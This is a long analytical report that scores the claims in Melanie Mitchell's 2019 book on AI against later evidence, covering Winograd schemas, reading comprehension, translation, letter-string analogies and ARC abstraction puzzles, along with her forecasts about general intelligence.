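# Melanie Mitchell's "Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans" (2019): Its Claims Scored

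## What the book claimed and how the claims are scored

*Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* is a popular science book by the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Farrar, Straus and Giroux published it in October 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Mitchell explains how the AI systems of the late 2010s worked, where they failed, and why she thought they were much further from human intelligence than the headlines suggested. Some of her claims described what machines could do in 2019 and others were about the future, and many can now be checked against later developments.

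*Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the 1979 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, drew Mitchell into AI. Hofstadter became her doctoral advisor at the University of Michigan, where they worked on a computer program that makes analogies, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *New book* (2019). By 2019 she was a professor at Portland State University and an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems.

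The idea for the book came from a 2014 meeting at Google's offices in Mountain View, where some of the company's AI researchers had invited Hofstadter to speak. Mitchell went along. As she told the physicist Sean Carroll in a podcast interview, *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, Hofstadter startled his listeners by saying how much AI terrified him. He had in mind a program by the composer David Cope that imitated other composers by fairly simple pattern-matching. An audience of music theorists and composers could not tell its imitation of Chopin from the real thing. Hofstadter feared that if such simple tricks could do that, the human qualities he valued most were shallow. He was not worried about hostile machines. The engineers were confident that human-level AI was getting close. Mitchell shared neither his terror nor their confidence, and decided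 to find out the real state of the field.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2019) set out to answer how intelligent the best programs were, what they could do, when they failed, and how soon people needed to worry about machines surpassing them. *Ten Years Away*, Kassan's review for *Skeptic* magazine, quotes the "take-home message" from Mitchell's last chapter that people "overestimate AI advances and underestimate the complexity of our own intelligence". That message is too broad to test, since people can overrate AI in one year and underrate it in another. Whether it holds depends on the narrower claims that Mitchell used to support it.

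### Deep learning and language models in 2019

A neural network is a program built from simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights start out random. During training, the program compares the network's output for an example, such as a photograph labeled "dog", with the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts that weight slightly. Deep learning is this procedure with many layers and a lot of data. It has been the dominant method in AI since about 2012, though backpropagation is decades older. Mitchell attributed the boom mostly to internet data and fast parallel hardware, in a passage that appears in TechTalks' *The AI book every thinking human should read*.

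By 2019 the method worked very well on some narrow tasks. Phones transcribed speech, which Mitchell ranked as AI's greatest success so far. Programs picked out faces and objects in photographs, and AlphaGo, from Google's AI lab DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. But the method also failed in odd ways. Mitchell described to Carroll a network that recognized fire engines until researchers edited the pictures to put the engines upside down or in the sky. Another program played the Atari game Breakout better than any human, but could not play at all after researchers moved the paddle up by two pixels.

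Mitchell calls a system brittle when it makes errors on input that differs too much from its training examples. A related problem is the shortcut, a statistical pattern that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the task was meant to require. In an example from the book, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, a student trained a network to pick out photographs of animals and found that it was selecting photographs with blurry backgrounds.

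A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. The simplest kind is a table. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, Mitchell (2019) builds one from a single sentence in which "the" occurs five times, twice before "laws", so the table gives "laws" a probability of two in five after "the". A large language model uses a deep neural network instead of a table. In training, the network gets a passage with the last word hidden and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the right word slightly more probable, and repeats this process millions of times.

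OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on over 40 billion words of web text. It wrote fluent paragraphs that sometimes contradicted themselves, and when Mitchell tried it, it wrote that boiling water turns into iced water. Its successors are far larger, and developers usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

### The seven claims

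- Self-driving cars: where robust performance is critical, as in driving through a crowded city, Mitchell wrote that "humans are still needed in the loop". The wording comes from Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*.
- Winograd schemas: these are sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to, and they are meant to test common sense. The best program answered 61 percent correctly, according to Warne, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a programmer's detailed review, and guessing gets half.
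- Reading comprehension and translation: Mitchell thought it "extremely unlikely" that machines could ever match people at these "exclusively from online data, with essentially no real understanding" of language. Machine translations were, without correction by knowledgeable people, "still fundamentally unreliable".
- Analogy and abstraction: machines could not form abstract concepts as people do, or carry what they had learned in one situation over to another.
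- Common sense: machines lacked the concepts and everyday knowledge that "even a four-year-old child" brings to language, and without common sense they would not reach human performance.
- The limits of deep learning: even the most accomplished systems were brittle and prone to shortcuts. Whether a lack of humanlike understanding must always leave them so, Mitchell wrote, "no one knows".
- Superintelligence: AI was "far from general intelligence", and Mitchell did not believe that machine superintelligence was "anywhere on the horizon".

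### Reports, forecasts, conditions and concepts

These claims are of different types, and much of the argument about whether Mitchell was right comes from treating them as the same type.

Mitchell gave the 61 percent figure as the state of the art when she wrote, not as a prediction. It was correct if no program had done better by then, whatever later programs scored. In November 2019 she herself noted that GPT-2 had reached about 70 percent on one collection of schemas, and she gave no sign that she thought this contradicted the book.

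Mitchell had good reason to separate AI's current failures from forecasts about what it will be able to do, because she had once confused the two. She and many other AI researchers had believed that speech recognition would never become very accurate without an understanding of language. It did, and "we've been proven wrong", she writes in a passage that TechTalks quotes.

Her remark about superintelligence is a forecast, while her nearby statement that AI was far from general intelligence is a report on the field in 2019. Someone could agree with the report and still expect general intelligence to arrive in ten years. Because the forecast has no date, it can be scored as wrong once a superintelligent machine appears or is clearly close, but until then it can only be scored as holding so far.

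The sentence on translation and reading is a conditional forecast. It applies only to a machine that learns from online data alone and has essentially no real understanding, so a machine that translates as well as a person counts against Mitchell only if it meets both conditions. The condition about data can be checked, at least by a developer who knows what went into the training. The condition about understanding is harder to judge, because a defender of the claim can always reply that a machine that good must have understood something. The remark that translations were unreliable without human correction is a report on 2019, as the word "still" shows, and not a prediction.

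Other claims are about concepts. Mitchell wrote, "The lowest kindergartner in the school chess club is smarter than AlphaGo." Part of this is factual. AlphaGo's skill was useless for anything except Go, as Warne explains, whereas a child can use what she learned from chess elsewhere. The rest is a view about what "smarter" should mean. A later program that mastered a hundred games would make the factual part out of date but wouldn't settle the disagreement about the word. Mitchell acknowledges this difficulty, borrowing the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase word" for terms like intelligence, into which people have packed a jumble of meanings.

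### The scoring rule

For each claim, we set out what Mitchell said, as exactly as the sources allow, and what would count for or against it. We then judge the claim as it stood at the end of 2025, and separately note any change by December 2026.

| Claim | Type | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Report | Cars in busy cities that need a person at the wheel or constant remote help | Regular rides with nobody at the wheel and a crash record no worse than people's |
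| Winograd schemas | Report | Scores near chance once testers remove giveaway cues | Scores near the human level without those cues |
| Reading comprehension and translation | Report; conditional claim | Systems that stay below people, or match them only with more than online data | Human-level work from online data alone |
| Analogy and abstraction | Report; claim about concepts | Success only on puzzles that resemble the training examples | Success on new puzzles with altered rules |
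| Common sense | Report; conditional claim | Mistakes about objects, causes and people that no child would make | Reliable answers about unfamiliar everyday situations |
| Limits of deep learning | Report, with an open question | Failures after small changes to the input | Robust behavior on unfamiliar input from the same methods at larger scale |
| Superintelligence | Undated forecast; claim about concepts | No system that outdoes people in nearly every field, and none in view | Such a system, or strong evidence that one is near |

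Each claim receives one of four verdicts. A claim *held* if the evidence still fits it as Mitchell worded it. It *partly held* if the evidence fits only part of it, or fits it for only some systems. It was *overtaken* if later systems did something Mitchell reported machines could not do or expected they would not do. It is *not testable as stated* if no agreed observation would settle it, usually because it depends on a word such as "understanding" that has no agreed measure. A report of what machines could not do can be scored as overtaken even if it was accurate in 2019.

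The evidence comes from test scores, controlled experiments and systems in real-world use, which don't carry equal weight. A high score can come from a shortcut or from contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the training data. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes an AI system that did well at answering questions about scientific diagrams. When researchers withheld the diagrams, it could still do the task because the wording of the questions gave the answers away, so its score didn't measure how well it understood diagrams. A controlled experiment can expose such problems, though it usually covers a narrow task and a few models. A driverless taxi service is strong evidence about driving but tells us little about whether the software has common sense.

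Brittleness has become harder to test since 2019 because large language models have learned from so much text that outsiders often cannot tell what would be new to them. The Breakout program had learned only one game, so a raised paddle was clearly new to it. In the same interview, the interviewer, mathematician Steven Strogatz, reminded Mitchell of a remark from about 2021 that machines could not transfer their brilliance to other domains. He then asked about a recent case in which AI solved an old problem of Paul Erdős's by joining two parts of mathematics in an unexpected way. Mitchell called that creative, and said she did not know how to talk about transfer "when something's been trained on everything". A success on a slightly altered problem may therefore show only that the problem was less new than it looked, though a failure is still good evidence of brittleness.

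### Where the wording comes from

The wording of the claims comes mainly from signed reviews that quote the book at length, because paraphrases tend to make Mitchell sound more certain than she was. In the Christian Science Monitor's paraphrase, for example, she predicts that AI will not master speech recognition until machines understand the speaker. But in the passage TechTalks quotes, she asks whether the "last stubborn 10 percent" will take more data, more layers or actual understanding, and answers, "I'm leaning toward this last one, but I've been wrong before." Her answer should therefore be scored as a hunch. The second half of the common-sense claim also needs care, since it rests on the Monitor's paraphrase.

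Interviews and essays from the same months help to show what Mitchell meant, but this report scores only claims made in the book. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019), an opinion piece for *The New York Times* that she partly adapted from the book, she writes that generally intelligent AI will take "many decades, if not centuries". This report does not score the book on that prediction, which is much easier to score than the book's "anywhere on the horizon" but also much bolder.

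Reader-submitted quotations are the weakest source. Goodreads lists a line about computers being too stupid and having already taken over the world under Mitchell's name, although the quotation itself credits the AI researcher Pedro Domingos. Two other lines on the page, about "machine stupidity" and "a pile of narrow intelligences", may also be other people's words, so neither counts as her claim. The passage about keeping humans in the loop is more likely to be hers, because it contains the phrase "Throughout this book, I've described" and agrees with what she told Carroll about self-driving cars that month.

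A later edition could also confuse the record of what Mitchell claimed in 2019. The 2025 paperback, Mitchell (2025), *Artificial Intelligence*, has a new preface. According to the study guide SuperSummary's *Artificial Intelligence*, she credits ChatGPT there with answering commonsense questions about unfamiliar stories, and argues that the new systems still rest on the mechanisms she described in 2019, with more data and computing power. In July 2026, Strogatz asked her what had surprised her most. She said that training on huge amounts of human language and images had been enough to get this far, and added, "I never would've dreamed it." She made both comments with years of hindsight, and they don't change what she claimed in 2019.

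## Test scores: Winograd schemas, reading comprehension and translation

Mitchell's example of a Winograd schema is a pair of sentences. The first is "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", followed by the question of what was full. The second replaces "full" with "empty". People take "it" to mean the cup in the first sentence and the bottle in the second, usually without noticing the ambiguity.

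Grammar doesn't determine the answer, because a bottle and a cup can each be full or empty, and the two nouns come in the same order both times. A reader has to know that pouring moves liquid from one container to the other, so the bottle empties as the cup fills, and that "until" introduces the state in which the pouring stops. Pairing the sentences also makes simple rules fail, since a program that always picks the nearest noun will choose the cup both times and get one sentence wrong.

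The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. The rules excluded pairs that word associations would give away, such as one about whether a racecar or a school bus was going "fast". Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), who include two of the test's creators, give this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They also print an email that Hofstadter, Mitchell's former advisor, sent in February 2011. He predicted that the challenge would end up "spawning a whole host of new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without producing any understanding.

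### From 61 to 90 percent

Only one competition took place, in 2016. Six programs entered, and the best got 58 percent of 60 questions right. These questions were from a qualifying round. They were pronoun questions taken from published texts, and were easier to collect than true Winograd schemas.

Mitchell's figure of 61 percent was close to the best result when she was writing, though perhaps slightly below it. Kocijan and colleagues list a 2018 language model at 63.7 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences. If her figure is for the same set, the difference is about seven sentences.

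Language models then scored far above both figures. To test one, researchers replace "it" with "the cup" and then with "the bottle", and compare the probability the model gives to "was full" after each. The more probable version counts as its answer. In June 2019, four months before the book came out, a model with extra training on pronoun questions reached 89.0 percent on a related set of 145 sentences. Another reached 90.1 percent on the standard set of 273 that November.

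By then the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had built a harder test, described in *WinoGrande* (2019). Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, each with a blank and two possible fillers, and a program filtered out those that simple classifiers could solve from word statistics. The model that had scored 90.1 percent on the standard set scored 79.1 percent on the new one, compared with 94 percent for people. Mitchell reported in November 2019 that GPT-2 fell to 51 percent, about the level of guessing, after this filtering.

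OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, came close to the best scores on the standard set without special training on pronoun questions. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), it answered 88.3 percent of the 273 questions correctly with no examples in its prompt and 89.7 percent with one. On WinoGrande, it scored 70.2 percent with no examples and 77.7 percent with several.

| System | Year | Test | Score | People | Special training? |
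|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Standard 273 | 70.7% | About 92% | No |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Standard 273 | 90.1% | About 92% | Yes |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | WinoGrande | 79.1% | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Standard 273 | 88.3–89.7% | About 92% | No |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | WinoGrande | 70.2–77.7% | 94% | No |
| Unicorn | 2021 | WinoGrande | About 91% | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | WinoGrande | 87.5% | 94% | No |

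The human score for the standard set comes from a study of 143 of its sentences. WinoGrande has 1,767 test questions with secret answers, plus 1,267 public validation questions that many researchers use instead.

By 2026 researchers took success on schemas for granted and had moved on to studying how far it generalizes. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares systems on 11 sets of pronoun questions, some from ordinary texts and some written as tests. It concludes that no single set fully shows how well a system generalizes.

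### Shortcuts and contamination

Mitchell made a strong case against taking the scores at face value in *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine, December 2021). In her example, a sports car passes a mail truck because "it" was going faster, or slower. A model that has learned to associate sports cars with "fast" and mail trucks with "slow" can tell which vehicle "it" refers to in both sentences without knowing what passing is. Models had scored about 97 percent, roughly the human level, on the schemas in SuperGLUE, a group of language tests, but she wrote that many of those schemas allow such shortcuts.

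WinoGrande's filter may also have been too crude to catch every pattern that a huge network could exploit, and it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. When researchers used only complete pairs and required both answers to be right, models did much worse than people. Scores fall under this rule partly because one wrong answer fails the whole pair, so a model that gets 90 percent of single sentences right could get as few as 80 percent of pairs right.

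Scores may also be contaminated, because many of the original schemas appear in collections of training text. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 58.2 percent of them appeared in RedPajama, a public collection. Another collection, the Pile, contains about 30 percent.

Still, the shortcuts and leaks that researchers have measured don't explain most of the improvement. Human annotators identified 37 of the standard 273 sentences as solvable by simple word association. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average 57 percent. Bigger models may use subtler associations, but nobody has shown that these account for the other 30 points. Contamination explains scores on the original schemas much better than scores on WinoGrande, since only about 1 percent of WinoGrande's validation questions turned up online. The SuperGLUE test used schemas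 that its makers had not previously released.

Gevers and colleagues tested this more directly by rewording the WinoGrande validation questions so that the blank came last, then running ten open models on both versions. Every model scored 6 to 12 points lower on the reworded questions. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 78 to 70 percent. Someone who understood a sentence should do almost as well on a faithful paraphrase, so this result favors Mitchell. The researchers checked separately for memorization and found that it had very little effect.

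But the experiment changed the scoring as well as the wording. For the original wording, the researchers measured the probability of the words after the blank, and for the new wording, they measured the probability of the filler itself. Some of the drop may come from the new scoring. Also, 70 percent is well above chance, and none of the ten models was near the frontier by 2025.

Kocijan and colleagues accept that machines beat the test and conclude that it never measured common sense properly. The test's creators had assumed that because people use common sense to work out a pronoun, a machine would have to do the same. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for the choice. So a score of 90 percent doesn't show that Mitchell was wrong about common sense, but Winograd schemas can no longer be used as evidence that machines lack it.

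### Reading comprehension

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with a paragraph, and the answer is always a span, or run of consecutive words, in that paragraph. The program only has to find where the span starts and ends. The usual score, F1, combines the share of the program's words that are correct with the share of the correct words it found. A program that answers "Elway" when the correct span is "John Elway" gets 67 percent.

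In 2018 Microsoft and Alibaba each produced a program that beat Stanford's measure of human accuracy. According to Finnegan's *Chapter 13*, a student's answers to questions about the book, both companies suggested that their programs could read at least as well as people. Mitchell objected that extracting a span of text is not reading between the lines. In a story from earlier in the book that shows the difference, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Readers confidently say he didn't eat it, but the story never states this, so there is no span for a program to find.

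Programs of the time could also find the right span for the wrong reason. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a paragraph saying that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When asked who was 38 in that game, a program correctly named Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the program answered "Jeff Dean".

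To make such sentences, they changed names, numbers and other words in the question, invented an answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowd workers fixed the grammar. Across 16 programs, the average F1 score fell from 75 to 36 percent. People's scores fell too, from 93 to 80 percent, mostly because this version tried up to five added sentences and kept the worst result. With one added sentence picked at random, people scored 89 percent and the programs scored between 30 and 56 percent.

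Mitchell was therefore right that SQuAD scores did not show reading in the ordinary sense. SQuAD's makers later released SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) explains that these questions test whether a program can tell when the paragraph doesn't contain an answer.

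The book also cited the Allen Institute's science questions, on which such programs did far worse. Their scores on these also improved quickly. By 2020 a specially trained system had reached 78.5 percent on the harder set, while GPT-3 got just over 50 percent without special training. Most of the questions offer four answers, so guessing would get about 25 percent.

By 2022 Google's PaLM model often equaled or beat people on SuperGLUE and its predecessor, tests that include questions about short texts. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) warns against reading too much into such results. An earlier Google model, BERT, had come close to human scores on a test of understanding arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they removed this pattern, BERT did no better than chance.

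In her 2025 preface, Mitchell credits ChatGPT with answering questions like the hamburger one. This is some of the most telling evidence about newer models. It is not a controlled test, but she had good reason to look for failures.

### Translation

Mitchell was just as skeptical of companies that claimed human-level translation. Much of their evidence came from BLEU, a formula that counts how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. Human judges made only limited comparisons, and the systems did best on short, well-formed sentences. When Mitchell ran the restaurant story through a translation program, the program mishandled the idioms and tone.

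A mistranslated pronoun can change a sentence's meaning but barely affect its BLEU score, because only one word is wrong. Suppose a gardener uses the shovel more than the rake because "it" was poorly made. In German, the word for shovel is feminine and the word for rake is masculine, so a translator has to decide which tool was poorly made before choosing between "sie" and "er". Choosing "sie" would wrongly mean that the shovel was poorly made. Kocijan and colleagues report that researchers tested translation systems on sentences like this in 2021 and found that the systems handled them badly. In an essay from the same year, Mitchell mentions a study in which Google's system made significant errors in medical instructions.

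This evidence supports her statement that translations were unreliable without human correction, but all of it concerns systems older than ChatGPT. Scoring the claim for 2025 would require a blind test in which bilingual judges compare whole documents translated by chatbots and by professional translators.

### The "online data" sentence

In her boldest claim about language, Mitchell forecast that machines were "extremely unlikely" to match people on these tasks if they relied on online data alone and lacked real understanding.

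GPT-3 comes close to meeting the condition about data, since it learned from a huge body of mostly online text. Later chatbots don't strictly meet it, because developers also train them on answers and ratings that people produce for the purpose. That difference would be a weak defense of Mitchell's claim, because she was contrasting text with knowledge of the world and didn't think that what was missing was a little more text.

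The condition about understanding causes more trouble, because with it no result could count against the claim. If a model translates as well as most professionals but still makes some mistakes, a defender can say that it hasn't reached human level. Once the mistakes disappear, the defender can say that it must have understood.

Mitchell ruled out the second reply, at least for models trained only on text, in a 2021 Quanta Magazine essay, where she wrote that "a machine exposed only to language cannot gain such an understanding". If she is right, the sentence in the book is a plain forecast that no text-only machine will reach human level. The book's next sentence, which Kassan quotes, suggests the same view, since it says that "Language relies on commonsense knowledge and understanding of the world". But Mitchell doesn't say in the book that text can never provide that understanding, so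 a defender of the 2019 wording can still use either reply.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the argument about shortcuts. If models get human scores on reading tests through statistical patterns alone, then on those tests they have done what Mitchell thought extremely unlikely. She can answer that the tests don't measure real reading, and she was right about SQuAD, but then the standard for "human level" moves to a harder test each time models match human scores.

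By 2022 she was less sure. She and David Krakauer, a colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, described an evenly divided field. In a survey of 480 language researchers, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 percent disagreed. One side pointed to the models' performance, while the other argued that models learn the form of language from predicting words but not its meaning, and that people readily see understanding in anything fluent.

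Mitchell and Krakauer left open whether huge systems of correlations could produce abilities equivalent to understanding, or "competence without comprehension". Three years earlier, Mitchell had called nearly the same possibility extremely unlikely. The two also asked whether, if correlations could produce such abilities, it would still make sense to call them shortcuts.

Mitchell went further in May 2025, in a review of a book about language models for the TLS, a British literary weekly. She called it "indisputable" that the models generate language at a human level and said they had acquired language entirely from data, but she was not convinced that they have minds. This comes close to conceding the 2019 claim but doesn't, because writing fluently is a different skill from translating or reading.

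To test the claim, both sides would have to replace "real understanding" with something measurable. Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, calls understanding "ill-defined" but lists abilities that go with it in people, including causal models of the world and knowledge of one's own thinking. Testers could ask a model to explain why it matched a pronoun to a particular noun, or to say what would follow if one fact in a story changed. The developer would have to disclose the training data, and the translation and reading tests would have to use texts written after training ended. A model that matched people on translation and reading but failed the tests of understanding would refute Mitchell's claim.

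### Verdicts

- Winograd schemas: overtaken. The 61 percent figure was roughly right when Mitchell wrote it and out of date before the book appeared. GPT-4 later came within 7 points of people on WinoGrande without special training.
- Reading comprehension: partly held. Mitchell was right that SQuAD did not measure reading, but by 2025 machines could do some of the reading between the lines that she said they could not.
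- Translation: held for the dedicated systems that researchers tested up to 2021. The chatbots of 2025 remain unscored until there is a blind comparison with professional translators.
- Human level from online data without understanding: not testable as stated. Read as a forecast that text alone would never be enough, it is testable, and the SuperGLUE results already count against it.

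## Controlled experiments: analogy, abstraction and common sense

Much of Mitchell's case that machines do not understand rests on abstraction and analogy. A person who has the concept "inside" can recognize it in a letter in an envelope or a dot in a circle, and can use what they know about one case to deal with another. Mitchell claimed in the book that machines lacked both abilities.

Mitchell had worked on analogy and abstraction since the 1980s, using puzzles that need very little knowledge of the world. A Bongard problem shows six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say how the two sets differ. For example, one set might have large shapes and the other small ones. Copycat, the program she built with Hofstadter, solved analogies between short strings of letters. It had a small network of concepts, such as "successor" and "last", and could replace one concept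 with a related one when its first idea didn't work. For example, if abc becomes abd, the matching change to xyz would be to replace z with its successor, but z has none. Copycat could instead read the string in reverse, replace x with the letter before it, and answer wyz.

### One puzzle in two alphabets

If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? Most people answer pqrt, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But pqrd also fits the example, if the rule is "replace the last letter with d", so logic alone doesn't favor either answer. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) counts answers like pqrt as correct because people prefer them. The adults and children in the experiment never gave literal answers like pqrd, while four language models gave them 5 to 21 percent of the time.

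A language model could produce pqrt without any general idea of "next", because its training text is full of alphabetical sequences. One way to rule this out is to swap e and t, so that the alphabet starts a b c d t f g and later runs p q r s e u v. The example still fits the rule "take the next letter", but the right answer is now pqre. A solver who answers pqrt is still using the ordinary alphabet.

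Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) call such problems counterfactual tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* Another of their examples is arithmetic in base 9. A solver with a general method should do about as well on the altered version, so a large drop suggests that at least part of the skill depends on the familiar one. The drop doesn't show which part, and researchers soon disagreed about that.

### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

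Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some were as simple as the one above, and others had a complication, such as a target string in reverse order or with every letter doubled. GPT-3 beat the students' average, and its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs. It also beat the average of 40 students on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing, modeled on a standard intelligence test. The researchers had invented these matrices, so GPT-3 could hardly have memorized them. They concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text. If they were right, Mitchell's claim was out of date about three years after the book came out.

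Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that these tests could not establish that much, and found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then ran a larger comparison. They recruited 263 people online and gave each 14 problems, which used the ordinary alphabet, alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, or a list of symbols. Three GPT models got the same kinds of problems, with the alphabet printed in the prompt.

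On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 percent right, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols. The gap was much smaller on the hardest problems because almost everyone did badly, with people getting 26 percent right and GPT-4 20 percent.

Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices. On the original version, where the missing cell is always at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81 percent and people scored 72 percent. When the missing cell could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48 percent, while people scored 77 percent. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4 or people, so the models were not brittle under every change.

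Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accepted that GPT-4 did worse on shuffled alphabets but attributed this to difficulty with counting. A solver has to work out each letter's position to take a step in an unfamiliar alphabet, and language models were known to count badly. The researchers gave 99 people problems with steps of one place and another 97 people problems with steps of two. GPT-4 did worse than people overall, but a version that could write and run code did about as well as they did. It used code without being told to, and only to find the letters' positions.

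This is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the rule. It is weaker evidence that counting was the whole obstacle, because the researchers told the plain version to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first. They also tested the version with code on just 60 problems for each step size. Counting doesn't explain the result with the digit matrices either, since GPT-4 correctly located the missing cell every time Lewis and Mitchell asked.

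Stevenson and colleagues, who include Mitchell, compared four newer models with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. Both the people and the models attempted the same five types of problem in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
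| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children scored well below GPT-4o on the first list but well above it on the last. The researchers also checked whether the models could find neighboring items in each list. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three, yet its analogy score still fell by 22 points, so trouble finding positions can't fully explain the drop. However, the researchers cut off the models' answers after ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to work through a problem.

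Research on the models' internals suggests that they have some of the mechanisms needed for these puzzles, but that these are unreliable. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found that a smaller Llama model did worse as the alphabet moved further from its usual order. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a circuit for abstract rules in small models and checks it on letter strings. After two examples, the models could mostly apply a "next letter" rule, but one of them got the changed letter right only 24 percent of the time with a "previous letter" rule.

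Both sides were partly right. People transferred the skill to a new alphabet with no apparent effort, and models that had to answer immediately did not, but at least one model could do it when it could use code and work through the problem before answering. Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, but Lewis and Mitchell left such models for later work. The best evidence about them comes from puzzles that use grids instead of letters.

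### Grid puzzles and the rules behind the answers

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the second grid is a changed version of the first. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid, and only an exact match counts. In one simple puzzle of this kind, several shapes are stacked in a grid and the change removes the top and bottom ones. The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and basic geometry.

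*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) groups easier puzzles under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for 480 tests in all. A solver who understands a concept should be able to solve most of its variations. Later that year, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 still performed far worse than people.

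Two years later, the gap in scores had closed, at least for grids written as numbers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mitchell's group, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 along with models from Google and Anthropic. At medium effort, o3 solved 76 to 77 percent of the tests, compared with 73 percent for people. A pre-release version of o3, run at high effort, had already scored 88 percent on ARC puzzles that Chollet's team had not published.

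The study also asked each model to state its rule. For the puzzle with the stacked shapes, one person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the numbers that encoded their colors, and removed the first two. That rule fits every example by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

The researchers classified each stated rule by hand as intended, unintended or wrong. About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. Models also tended to describe grids using cells, rows and numbers, while people wrote about objects and shapes.

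This is the most direct evidence for Mitchell's view that a right answer can hide a different way of thinking, but the comparison was uneven. People saw colored pictures, while the models received numbers, which contained misleading patterns that people never saw. The researchers also could not classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct answers. Most of o3's correct answers did come with the intended rule, and a system that finds the intended abstraction most of the time differs from what Mitchell described in 2019.

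Given pictures instead of numbers, o3 got only 6 percent of the tests right at the medium setting, or 29 percent when it could run code. Here the scores understated its ability, because it stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the tests. It often understood the change but could not reproduce the grid.

### Harder tests in 2026

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle can use the rule in other ways. For each of 400 published puzzles, the model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, make up a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backward from a result to a possible starting grid. Five models, including GPT-5.4, solved 63 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five parts for only 21 to 58 percent of them. On 50 newly made puzzles, no model passed all five parts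 for more than 8 percent.

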